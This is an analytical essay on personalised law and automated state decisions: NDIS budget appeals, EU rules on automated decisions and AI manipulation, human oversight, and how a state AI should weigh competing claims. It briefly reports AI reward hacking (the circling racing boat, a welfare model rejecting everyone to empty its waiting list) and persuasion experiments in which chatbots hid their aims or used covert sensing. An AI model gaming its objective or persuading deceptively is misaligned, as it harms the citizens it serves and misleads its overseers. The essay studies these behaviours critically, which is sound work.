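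Under the new power, only the chief executive can replace a computer's decision with a better one, and they can't delegate this to staff. Brennan and colleagues expect a bottleneck. If the computer got one claim in a thousand wrong, it would make about 660 errors a day. Appeals will deal with some of these, since people keep any right of appeal they would have had against a human decision. But where no such right existed, the law doesn't create one, so people can only complain to the agency and hope that the chief executive acts. Brennan and colleagues also feared that the chief executive could not internally review automated decisions, because the law treats them as the chief executive's own. The revised memorandum describes a clause that allows these reviews.

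### What an appeal can change

People who disagree with their budget can ask the agency for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Review Tribunal. The tribunal conducts a merits review, which means it takes the official's place and decides what the right result is. According to the Queensland Law Handbook (2025), most cases about the scheme end in an agreement between the agency and the applicant. Otherwise, the tribunal can confirm, vary or replace the decision.

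The route will stay the same under the new system, but reviewers will have less to decide. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) explains that reviewers will no longer consider each support separately. They will check whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether the official applied the budget rules correctly. They can also review matters such as the length of each funding period and who manages the money. If the assessment was wrong, they can arrange a full or partial reassessment, which may reduce the budget.

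In the invented example, a reviewer could correct the error if an official had typed 12 hours instead of 20. If the person really needed 30 hours, a new assessment could raise the budget to $101,400. But if the person needed 20 hours and the help cost $80 an hour, they would be $15,600 short, and the reviewer could do nothing unless the rules allowed an adjustment. The amending law specifically lets the rules set an amount below the actual cost of a support and cap that amount. The person could argue in court that the rules went beyond what the law permits, but that would be a much bigger case.

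Brennan and colleagues say that the tribunal would be limited to ordering another assessment. The department describes the tribunal's powers as slightly broader, but Brennan and colleagues' main point seems right. A tribunal that heard convincing evidence from a doctor could not add ten hours itself. Settlements may also become harder to reach, because the agency will have less freedom to offer a figure between the two sides' positions. The rules are still in draft, and the department has asked the public when people should get a new assessment, so the government could still broaden access to reassessment.

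Complaints about the objective are even less likely to succeed. The National Disability Insurance Agency's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026) announces reductions in funding for community participation and daily living skills, and says the change "isn't a reviewable decision". The change takes effect for each person when the agency makes, reassesses or renews their plan. Someone who loses support can't ask the tribunal to treat them as an exception, though a tribunal may not be the right place to reverse the reductions themselves, because Parliament gave the minister the power to make them. People whose circumstances have changed can ask for a reassessment, and those who need 24-hour care can apply for extra funding if their budget for the relevant supports is at least $215,030.

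Courts can do little about the size of a budget because, in judicial review, they decide whether a decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses application to restore disability support funding* (2026) reports the case of a 17-year-old with severe autism and epilepsy who was leaving school. His father asked for more support in August 2026, but the agency reduced the funding in September and provided limited interim support in October. For the purposes of the urgent application, the court accepted that the cuts put the teenager at risk of inadequate care because both his parents had disabilities, but it held that it could not replace the agency's decision with its own. The tribunal was due to hear the case in December. The case was not decided under the new system, but it shows how much depends on the tribunal's powers.

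The government has a reasonable case for change. The agency has no standard way to record what support someone needs, and the department says this has led to inconsistent decisions and more disputes. Appeals can be slow and expensive, which favours people who can pay for reports or have relatives who can argue for them. Under a standard method, two people with the same assessed needs should get similar budgets. If the rules are public, someone could show that the agency had departed from the amount for their level of need, a comparison that tailoring usually removes. The agency also intends to offer plans of up to five years and more choice over spending.

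Saving money is another aim of the reforms. SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reports that the May budget projected savings of $37.8 billion over four years, and that critics expect the cuts to cause harm. Evidence that a method treats like cases alike doesn't show that it gives people enough, because it could consistently give them too little.

The government also made some concessions. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) describes Senate amendments under which a request for a reassessment counts as refused if the agency hasn't answered within 90 days, so the person can appeal instead of waiting indefinitely. The agency must also tell people that they owe a debt and why, give them 28 days to respond and explain any decision to recover it. These protections would have been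 valuable under Robodebt. An independent review will examine the law, including its effect on appeals. The revised memorandum ties it to a review that must begin in October 2027, but the department's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) says it will take place in 2029, when many people will already have new budgets.

### Explanations under EU law

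Australia has no general law on automated decisions by government, although the Robodebt royal commission recommended that the government consider one. The EU's main data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), has included such rules since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone if the decision has legal effects or affects them similarly seriously. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises.

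The last exception matters most for personalised law, because a parliament could use it to authorise personal speed limits. When a decision is based on a contract or consent, the GDPR guarantees that people can give their view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. If a national law authorises the decision, that law must contain "suitable measures" to protect people, but the GDPR doesn't specify them.

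Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made the right more useful. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, a lender had refused someone a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning would probably apply to a public authority whose officials nearly always approved a model's result. The court didn't say how often officials would have to depart from the model for the decision to count as theirs.

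In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used their data. Sending a complicated formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to explain how different data would have changed the result, such as by telling the driver that the limit would be 38 without the brother's crashes. If a company says the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person can see. This puts people in a considerably better position than Idaho's claimants were in at the start.

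Such an explanation is good for finding wrong data, and it can reveal that a model relied on something irrelevant. It won't show how often the model is wrong about other people or whether the state chose a good objective.

The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they believe those effects harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to decide who can get essential benefits. The person can ask for a clear account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR's rule, this right applies even if an official made the final decision. But the Act's definition of AI leaves out programs that only follow rules written by people, so it might not cover a simple budget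 formula.

The right to an explanation was due to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for this group of high-risk systems until 2 December 2027. The postponement concerns the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, so someone could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect until the definition of those systems applies. December 2027 is therefore the safer date to rely on.

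### When an official checks the result

Many of these protections rely on a person to check what the machine has done. Endicott and Yeung's principle of public agency also requires officials who can give reasons, which is difficult for someone who only approves a figure. Brennan and colleagues write that a human's involvement reduces automation "only if the human has real power over the outcome".

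Officials have several reasons to accept a system's result. Smuha mentions pressure to close cases quickly, too little information to question the result and the "air of authority" that mathematics gives it. Rejecting the result may also take an extra step, such as writing a justification. Sometimes officials can't help the people affected. After Indiana started automating its welfare applications in 2006, the system treated small departures from the procedure, even a missed phone call from a caseworker, as a refusal to cooperate. People lost benefits, and caseworkers couldn't easily put this right.

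Poland began using a computer program in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Officials could change the result, but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. In Australian aged care, according to Brennan and colleagues, assessors must accept the level of funding that a computer tool produces, so an assessor who sees a mistake can't correct it. By March 2026 people had made 834 requests for review, but we can't tell much about the tool's accuracy from that number without knowing how many assessments there were or how many requests succeeded.

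There is also evidence that people can catch errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. A technical fault had given them the wrong risk score for some families. The staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault. Unlike Australia's aged-care assessors, they had other information about each family and could make their own decisions.

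How often officials overrule a system is a poor measure of how well they check it. Suppose a model makes 1,000 decisions and gets 50 wrong. Officials who changed 50 decisions at random would probably correct two or three mistakes and spoil about 47 good decisions. Officials who changed only 20, all of them wrong, would do far more good. A very low rate like Poland's could mean that the program was usually right, but it is more likely that busy officials didn't look closely.

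Human review can therefore work, but only when the reviewer has information the model lacks, enough time to consider it and the power to change the result. An official who approves decisions inside the agency often lacks at least one of these. Under Australia's planned system, an official will check that each assessment report is complete and follows the rules. This may catch missing information but is unlikely to catch a bad formula. An independent tribunal is a better safeguard, but most people won't reach one, and the teenager in the Federal Court case had to wait months for his hearing.

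The Australian agency must now report each year what kinds of automated decisions its chief executive found to be wrong. These reports could help prevent another Robodebt by revealing errors that affect many people, but they will include only errors that somebody noticed. The agency could find out how many errors its staff miss by testing them on invented cases with deliberate mistakes.

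## When tailoring becomes manipulation

People can appeal against a decision, but a state can also influence them without making one, for example through how it words a letter or which job it lists first. If a model chooses the wording or order most likely to sway a particular person, that person may never know there was anything to complain about.

Hellgardt's example of youth unemployment shows how this might begin. A government wants more young people to accept jobs that fall short of what they hoped for. It threatens Anna with a fine and offers Tom an extra paid holiday if he accepts a job within a week, because its model predicts that these are the incentives each will respond to best.

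### Reasoning, disclosure and interest

A nudge presents a choice in a way that predictably changes what people do, without forbidding any option or changing its cost much. *'Hypernudge'* (Yeung, 2017) describes three objections to nudges: the designer may have bad motives, the nudge may bypass people's reasoning, and people may be unable to see it. These objections suggest three tests for manipulation: whose interest the influence serves, whether it bypasses the person's reasoning, and whether it would still work if disclosed.

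Anna's fine is coercive and probably unfair, but it isn't manipulative. It doesn't bypass her reasoning, because she knows what refusing the job will cost and can decide whether refusing is worth it. The fine would also still work if the government told her why it had chosen a fine for her. But the government would struggle to defend that choice, because Tom can refuse the same job and lose only the chance of a holiday, and the fact that threats work on Anna is a poor reason to treat her worse. The policy serves the public interest in lower unemployment, possibly at Anna's expense, but that is true of many legitimate laws.

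Tom's holiday is an open offer too, but his deadline could be a problem. If everyone gets a week because employers need an answer, the deadline is ordinary policy. If the model chose a week for Tom because he makes poor decisions in a hurry, the deadline works by keeping him from thinking it through. Ben-Shahar would use evidence of rashness to give impulsive shoppers longer to change their minds, but a government could use the same evidence to decide whom to rush.

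Defaults are harder to judge because they work partly through inertia. They needn't be manipulative. For example, the law has to divide an estate somehow when there is no will, and it can tell everyone how. But defaults can become manipulative when the state predicts who won't notice a bad one. Suppose a benefits office has a full plan and a cheaper basic plan, and everyone would be better off with the full one. If the basic plan is the default, 20 percent of people switch. A model that could identify those people would let the office give them the full plan from the start. Everyone would end up with the same plan as before, but nobody would need to switch, so the people most likely to complain would have no reason to, and the office could claim that everyone was satisfied. This arrangement fails all three tests, since it relies on the other 80 percent not paying attention, would stop working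 if the office explained it to them, and saves money at their expense.

There is nothing wrong with a message that persuades someone by giving them good reasons to change their mind. It is manipulative if it works by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, come close to running the disclosure test. They had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when people saw no notice, and by 13.1 points when a label identified the chatbot as an AI. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, which included hiding its aim to persuade, support rose by only 6.3 points.

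About half the effect survived disclosure. Some people may have dismissed good arguments once they knew somebody was trying to influence them, so the lost half doesn't measure how much of the persuasion was manipulative. People told about the influence attempt also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. A government that hid its aims might similarly lose trust when people found out.

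Warning people that a message is tailored may be less effective than warning them about the sender's purpose. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested pop-up warnings about political ads tailored to people's personalities. The tailored ads were still more persuasive. These warnings disclosed how the sender had chosen the ad, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's notice disclosed the sender's aim.

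The reasoning test comes closest to defining manipulation. A state with good intentions can still fail it by tricking people for their own benefit, and Yeung notes the objection that exploiting people's weaknesses is disrespectful even then. The interest test is more useful for judging how serious the manipulation is. Disclosure is the most practical check, because officials can ask themselves before sending a letter whether they would be willing to explain it to the recipient.

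### Hypernudges

Yeung uses "hypernudge" for a choice setting that a system continually adjusts to one person. She compares a speed hump with Google Maps. A driver can ignore either one, but the hump stays the same, and it slows ambulances as well as reckless drivers. If a driver ignores a suggested turn, Google Maps works out a new route from the car's position and the traffic. Data from each driver also help it guide others. Like a personalised rule, a hypernudge is attractive because it avoids treating everyone alike.

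A hypernudge for Anna might be an employment app that reorders the job vacancies it shows her every morning, varies the wording and timing of its reminders, and keeps whichever changes lead her to apply. Each change could seem harmless by itself, but after six months neither Anna nor her caseworker could explain why she had applied for one job and never seen another.

This makes disclosure difficult. Yeung imagines a cafeteria with a sign explaining that it displays healthy food more prominently to help customers choose it. The sign may make the nudge acceptable, especially if people can eat elsewhere, though it may also weaken the effect. Anna can't take her unemployment claim to another state, and a notice on her app would have to describe a system that changes daily. Yeung also doubts that people would read such notices, citing an estimate that a person would need 244 hours a year to read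 every privacy policy they encounter online.

Yeung wrote mainly about companies, but policymakers have already recognised the potential of data-driven nudging too, according to *nudge units and data driven nudging* from bidt, a Bavarian research institute. Governments usually need to cooperate with private companies, such as telecommunications providers, to do this, and that cooperation could shift power further away from individuals.

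### Do personalised nudges work better?

The best recent trial found that personalized nudges had a modest effect, although Yeung calls hypernudges "extremely powerful and potent". Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 American users of Fitbit activity trackers for 60 days. One group got no nudges. The other three got one message a day from the same collection of about 155. The researchers chose messages at random for the second group and matched them to answers from an initial survey for the third. For the fourth, an algorithm chose each message's theme and time using personal data such as recent step counts, and learned from the results. The table shows how many more steps a day this adaptive group gained than each of the others, among the 7,711 people with enough data.

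| Adaptive nudges compared with | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| No nudges | 296 | 210 |
| Random nudges | 218 | 147 |
| Nudges matched to a survey | 238 | 135 |

In the second month, the main test, the adaptive group's lead over the two other nudged groups was not statistically significant. The results are compatible with a lead of anywhere from zero to about 300 steps a day. People started at around 5,600 steps a day, so even 147 more would be an increase of less than 3 percent. Matching messages to the survey was no better than choosing them at random. Continual adjustment therefore seems more promising than a one-off profile, but its advantage may not last.

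Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, report a much larger effect. They gave 233 students in Beijing weekly reports on their energy use. Students who also received personalised advice from a language model cut their electricity use by 32.4 percent, compared with 14.1 percent for those who got a text report and 16.0 percent for those who got an illustrated one. But no group received general advice, so the gain may have come from getting any advice, personalised or not. The same is true of *NudgeRank* (2024), where personalised health nudges led to 6.2 percent more steps in one group and 1.9 percent more in another, compared with people who got no nudges.

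Tailoring can also backfire. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, showed Americans short charity appeals and let them donate from a ten-cent bonus. Some appeals matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were generic, and some were written for a different sort of person. In the first experiment (658 people), matched appeals raised no more than generic ones. In the second (642 people), matched appeals raised an average of 13.7 percent of the bonus, compared with 11.1 percent for generic ones. Readers in that experiment rated AI-written appeals about 4.9 out of 7 for persuasiveness when generic or matched, but only 4.55 when mismatched. A state that often misjudged people could therefore do better with one message for everyone.

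### Persuasion with and without personal data

The largest study of AI persuasion also found that personal data added little. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with language models. In some conversations the model had the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, sometimes along with facts such as age and party. The researchers measured changes in agreement on a 100-point scale.

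| Change to the model or how people encountered it | Added persuasion |
|---|---|
| Using data about the person | 0.43 points |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 points |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 points |
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.94 to 3.60 points |

Personal data had a real effect on persuasion, but it never exceeded one point with any method tested. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A message full of factual claims may look like an appeal to reason and still mislead people if some of those claims are wrong.

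These results seem to conflict with a widely cited finding from 2025. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people debated either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents had personal information about them. The odds of moving towards the opponent's view were 81.2 percent higher with a personalised GPT-4 than with a human who had no such information. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites this figure as evidence of a consensus that personalisation is decisive. But the comparison changes two things: it replaces a human with a machine and gives the machine personal data.

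Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the effect of tailoring. The original paper reported a statistically significant difference, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) reports a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 48.7 percent, with a plausible range from a 2.9 percent fall to a 127.6 percent rise. That range includes a small effect like the one Hackenburg and colleagues found.

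Two studies of written political messages in 2024 also reached different conclusions. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* found no advantage from tailoring messages with GPT-4, even when GPT-4 used more facts about each person. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found a small advantage from matching ads to personality, and estimated that matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. But that estimate compares well-matched ads with typically mismatched ones. Caffier and colleagues' results suggest that some of the difference could be a penalty for a poor match, so the gain over a generic ad may be smaller. The estimate also relies on how persuasive people said the ads were, not on whether their opinions changed.

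Little research has addressed this question directly. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly personalised its AI messages. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Repeated contact had more effect than personalisation on how close they felt to the chatbot and how useful and competent they found it, although personalisation did affect how they shared information and sought advice. A government app that people had to use every day might therefore gain influence even without a detailed profile of them.

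Wei, Qu and colleagues (*Sensed but Not Told*, 2026) secretly gave a chatbot readings of people's heart rate and pupil size from a virtual-reality headset. People rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had this data. After they learned about the sensing, the difference fell to 0.33 points. Covert sensing like this is closer to a hypernudge than a questionnaire is. But the study had only 24 participants, and the chatbot also received extra instructions to adapt its tone when it had the data. Disclosure always came halfway through, so the drop might reflect tiredness or familiarity.

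The evidence gives little reason to think that today's personal profiles make AI irresistible, and more reason to worry about persuasive AI in general. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) used the strategy that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues, which was to supply information. Restricting a state's use of personal data would leave this kind of persuasion largely intact. But none of these experiments tested a system that could combine tax, health and employment records and adjust to each person for years.

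### Manipulating the public as a whole

Even a small average effect can matter if one sender reaches everyone. Yeung points out that a speed hump affects one or two cars at a time, while a change to Facebook's algorithm can affect millions of people at once. She also discusses "digital gerrymandering", Jonathan Zittrain's term for a platform using data to influence how individuals vote. A government that controlled personalised messages could do the same to stay in office.

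Klass argues that individual commands would also make wrongdoing by lawmakers harder to detect. Suppose a minister wanted to offer more paid holidays to young people in districts that could decide the next election. A general rule would have to name those districts, and the opposition would object. In a personalised scheme, someone could add a small weight to the model so that 30 percent of jobseekers in those districts got Tom's offer, compared with 20 percent elsewhere. Each jobseeker would see only their own letter. Journalists could find the pattern if they had the data, but the state would decide whether to release it.

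A government could also mislead the public without telling any individual an obvious lie. It might promise homeowners that a building plan will protect house prices, and tell young renters that the same plan will make homes affordable. Either claim might persuade a reasonable person. If everyone saw both claims, people would ask how one plan could do both. Tailored messages keep that question from being raised, so a message can pass the reasoning test for each recipient and still make it harder for citizens to reason together.

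Supporters of personalised law recognise the danger of abuse. In his Verfassungsblog essay, Ben-Shahar says that vast amounts of personal data are dangerous in a government's hands and calls China's social credit system a "startling warning". Levy worries that personalised law could become "opaque behavioral steering" without strict limits, even in a democracy.

### What the EU bans

The EU's AI Act has banned some of these practices since February 2025, for public bodies as well as companies. One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the system seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban, with the same harm requirement, covers systems that distort people's behaviour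 by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation.

The requirement of significant harm excludes a lot of manipulation. If the model rushed Tom into a decent job, the government would have manipulated him, but probably without violating these bans. The bans would be more likely to apply if the model deceived a disabled jobseeker into work that damaged her health. They are also hard to apply to small shifts in opinion across a whole population, because it may be impossible to show significant harm to any one person.

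The ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate or classify people over time using their social behaviour or known or predicted personal characteristics. It applies if the score leads to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated setting, or to treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. A lower speed limit based on a driving record would probably be allowed, but one based on social media posts might not be. This could rule out some uses of such data that Ben-Shahar has suggested. Anna's fine might also count as unjustified treatment based on a predicted personality trait, but only if the government's profile of her involves this kind of evaluation over time.

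These bans don't cover messages that officials write without AI, and the Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. It also lets each member state decide how far regulators can fine public bodies. Since 2 August 2026, chatbot providers have had to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, but this kind of label made no difference in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

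### Uniform rules also steer people

A supporter of tailoring could reply that ordinary law steers people too, since a form has to list some option first and a default has to favour some outcome. Uniform defaults can also have very large effects, as Sunstein's car insurance example showed, and none of the personalised messages in these experiments had an effect close to that size.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks steering is wrong in itself. Tailoring can even reduce steering, for example by leaving alone people who would have taken a job anyway. But under a uniform rule, the government has to choose one approach and defend it to everyone it affects. It can't base a deadline on one person's weakness, and if a week is too short, everyone who gets the letter has a reason to complain.

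The government could also give Anna and Tom the same terms, with a fine for refusing and a holiday for accepting within a reasonable time. Suppose 1,000 young people would all take jobs under either policy, and half of them are like Anna. The government would pay for 500 holidays under the tailored policy and 1,000 under the uniform one. Under the tailored policy, it would also have to explain to the people like Anna why they got no holiday.

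## What a state's AI system should aim at when citizens' interests diverge

The policy that treated Anna and Tom differently at least had one clear aim, getting young people into jobs. Most laws have several aims, and a model can't balance them until somebody decides how much weight each one gets. The formula for speed limits, for example, needs weights because a model designed only to minimise road accidents would set every limit at zero.

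### Putting numbers on a law's purpose

Legislators usually leave the weights vague. This can help a bill pass, because a member who cares most about safety and one who cares most about commuters can both vote for it. That would be harder if the bill had to state how many hours of travel time are worth one injury.

A precise objective can still measure the wrong thing. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an AI system trained to get a high score in a boat-racing game. It did so by going round in circles and never finished the race. A welfare office could make a similar mistake if it judged a model by the length of the waiting list, since the model could empty the list by rejecting everyone on it.

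A state could avoid choosing weights by training a model to predict what judges would decide. This might work for questions such as whether someone is an employee or an independent contractor, if there are many past rulings and lawmakers are broadly content with them. Decisions would become more consistent. But the model would copy any bias that most judges shared, and it would keep applying their priorities after the public's had changed. There are also no past rulings on new kinds of rule, such as personal speed limits.

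*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) argues that choosing the criteria by which AI allocates goods such as educational opportunities is a judgement about justice, not merely a technical one. If legislators don't specify how much weight a criterion gets and an engineer sets it, the engineer has made that judgement for them.

### Why a personal assistant is a poor model

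An AI assistant with one user has a simpler task, but it could still have several aims. Gabriel distinguishes between following a person's instructions, doing what they intend, satisfying the preferences their behaviour reveals, satisfying the preferences they would have if they were rational and well informed, and promoting their interests. He mostly discusses these options for one person and one system, and they don't settle a conflict between two people, such as a driver and a cyclist who want different speed limits.

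In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel (2025) makes a related argument, developed with Geoffrey Keeling. Developers often want AI to follow human intentions, or to be helpful, honest and harmless. Gabriel and Keeling think both aims give too little guidance when a system deals with several parties, and they propose framing alignment as a question of how to treat people's claims fairly. A benefits system could be helpful and honest with every applicant and still have no way to decide who gets the last available hour of care.

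*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that an AI system works well when it meets the needs of its users and society in a way that fits society's ideals. This standard suits a state system better, but the state still has to choose between people whose needs conflict.

### Three people and 100 hours of care

Suppose a public agency has 100 hours of care to divide among three people, whose well-being scores are 20, 40 and 60. Each hour raises the first person's score by 0.2, the second's by 0.5 and the third's by 0.8. The third person might be recovering from an operation, and the first might have a condition that care relieves only slightly. The table shows four ways to divide the hours, rounded to whole numbers.

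| Approach | Hours for each person | Scores afterwards | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the total as high as possible | 0, 0, 100 | 20, 40, 140 | 200 |
| Make the lowest score as high as possible | 100, 0, 0 | 40, 40, 60 | 140 |
| Equal shares | 33, 33, 33 | 27, 57, 87 | 170 |
| Save 40 hours, then equal shares | 20, 20, 20 | 24, 50, 76 | 150 |

The agency in this example can measure well-being on a common scale and predict exactly how much each person will benefit. No real agency could do either. Even with perfect information, the model can't choose between the rows until somebody sets its objective.

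### What people want and what is good for them

The agency could try to give people what they want. This respects their own judgement about their lives, and the agency can find out what they want by asking. But if all three want the same 100 hours, the agency can't decide how to divide the hours from their preferences alone.

Suppose instead that they ask for 20, 60 and 70 hours, and the agency cuts each request by a third to stay within its budget. The first person gets only 13 hours because she asked for so little. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's point that people who have had hard lives may learn to expect less. A system that relied on their preferences would therefore give them less.

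Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, go further, arguing that combined human preferences are the wrong target for AI even when people agree. They point out that people say they want accurate answers but reward AI systems for agreeing with them. This is a good reason for an agency to check whether people benefit from what they choose, but a weaker reason to overrule them, because someone who needs care often knows better than an official whether she would rather have help cooking or leaving the house.

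If the agency aimed at each person's welfare, it could give the first person more than she requested. Gabriel sees two advantages in serving people's interests. An AI system that did so would not help people harm themselves, and most people agree on the basic elements of a good life, such as health, shelter and education. But every extra hour would benefit whoever received it, so this aim doesn't determine how to divide the hours either. Gabriel accepts that a system would need further principles for weighing one person's interests against another's and deciding whose interests count. A state that always did what it thought best for people could also force care on someone who had refused it, which would conflict with Endicott and Yeung's principle of private agency.

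### The highest total or the worst-off person

Maximising total welfare does determine how to divide the hours. An improvement counts equally whoever receives it, and the agency gets the most benefit from its limited hours. The drawback is that all 100 hours go to the person who was already best off. The first person gets nothing because her condition is hard to relieve, although that may be why she needs care.

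This aim may appeal to developers because it suits the way they train AI. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward, which Gabriel compares to maximising happiness. Rights are harder to build in, because they rule out certain actions however much good those actions would do. He therefore doubts that engineers can solve the technical problem first and add whatever values they like later. If he is right, a state could end up maximising a total mainly because that was easiest to build.

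Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, tested how language models allocate opportunities without a fixed formula. Each of 20 models assigned questions, which stood for job opportunities, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. On an equality scale from 0 (one recipient gets everything) to 1 (everyone gets the same), the models scored between 0.42 and 0.64, while a simple rule that gave each question to the recipient that had received the fewest scored 0.96.

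Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models favoured total output over equality. But the most efficient model was only 57 percent as efficient as a simple rule that favoured the best performers, so the models produced a lot of inequality and still fell far short of the possible output. On a measure that combined efficiency and equality, assigning questions at random did better than 15 of the 20 models. The models also distributed questions more equally when their instructions included threats or temptations. These were models from 2025 distributing work to software, so we can't infer from the results how a current model would treat people. The results are still a reason for a state to specify its objective and test the system, because a model's default behaviour may not follow any sensible principle.

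The agency could instead try to make the lowest score as high as possible. The person with the greatest need then wouldn't have to give up anything for someone better off. But the agency would spend 100 hours raising her score by 20 points, when the same hours could have raised the second person's by 50. Even if she gained only 0.01 points an hour, she would get all 100 hours, for a total gain of one point.

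One compromise gives more weight to gains for people with lower scores. If a gain counts in inverse proportion to the person's current score, the best division is about 18, 38 and 43 hours. The first person still gets the fewest, because care helps her so little. If a gain counts in inverse proportion to the square of the score, the hours are about 66, 25 and 8, and the final scores are 33, 53 and 67. Both formulas give priority to the worst off, but the first person gets about 18 hours under one and 66 under the other. A law that required "priority to the worst off" would therefore leave most of the decision to whoever chose the formula.

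*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* describes another approach, based on the philosopher John Broome's idea that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If the agency judged the three claims to be in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, it would give the claimants about 50, 33 and 17 hours. If it had a single place in a care home, it could hold a lottery with the same odds. Everyone would have some chance, but one time in six the place would go to the person with the weakest claim. The agency would also have to decide whether a strong claim means great need or a large expected benefit, because in this example the person with the greatest need is not the one expected to benefit most.

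### Principles that people with different values could accept

Gabriel suggests that a society look for principles for AI that people can accept for different reasons. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. Gabriel doesn't think a society should look for the one true moral theory and build it into AI, because people would still disagree about which theory was true, and those who disagreed would have to live under values others had imposed on them.

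Human rights are a promising source of such principles, since they have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid governments from harming people, so they are little help in deciding how to divide care. A right to receive care would be more useful, but rights to goods and services have less support.

People who support the same principle may also interpret it differently. Gabriel cites a survey of 84 documents on AI ethics that found growing agreement on five principles, including fairness and transparency, but considerable disagreement about how to interpret and apply them. All three people in the care example could sincerely support fairness and still choose different rows of the table.

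Gabriel also considers what principles people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know who they will be. He tentatively suggests that they would oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose, and might give priority to the worst off. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the three people would have an average score of about 67 if the agency maximised the total, 57 with equal shares and 47 if it raised the lowest score. A person who cared only about the average would choose the first approach, while a very cautious person would choose the last, because it guarantees a score of at least 40. So people behind the veil can't favour themselves, but they could still disagree about how much risk to accept.

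A third possibility is to combine people's actual views, through votes or deliberation for example, which raises questions about procedure.

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel argues that AI systems in important social roles must meet a standard of public justification, support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst off. Under these requirements, the agency would struggle to justify giving all the care to the third person if it had to explain that decision to the first. But it could reasonably defend equal shares, or either formula that favours lower scores, in public. Gabriel's principles therefore seem more useful for rejecting bad objectives than for finding a single right one.

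### The government in office or the law

The agency's system could do what the government tells it to. Ministers in a democracy have a claim to decide, which a software company lacks, because voters can remove them. Ministers can also respond quickly when something goes wrong. If Parliament has cut the care budget, a minister may legitimately order the agency to provide 60 hours instead of 100, even though all three people will be worse off than if they had shared the 100 hours equally.

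But a system that served only the minister's wishes would also, if instructed, move hours to a district the governing party hoped to win, or take them from someone who had criticised the minister. The right to govern has legal limits, and a minister's instructions may exceed them.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* proposes making the law itself an alignment target, mainly on grounds of legitimacy. In a democracy, legislators make laws through a public process and have to balance competing interests, and courts decide what the laws mean in disputed cases. When legislators amend a law, the target changes too. The paper contrasts the law with the principles that AI companies write for their own models, which can conflict and give little guidance on how to resolve the conflict. Lawyers have methods for resolving such conflicts, including tests of whether a measure's harm is proportionate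 to its purpose.

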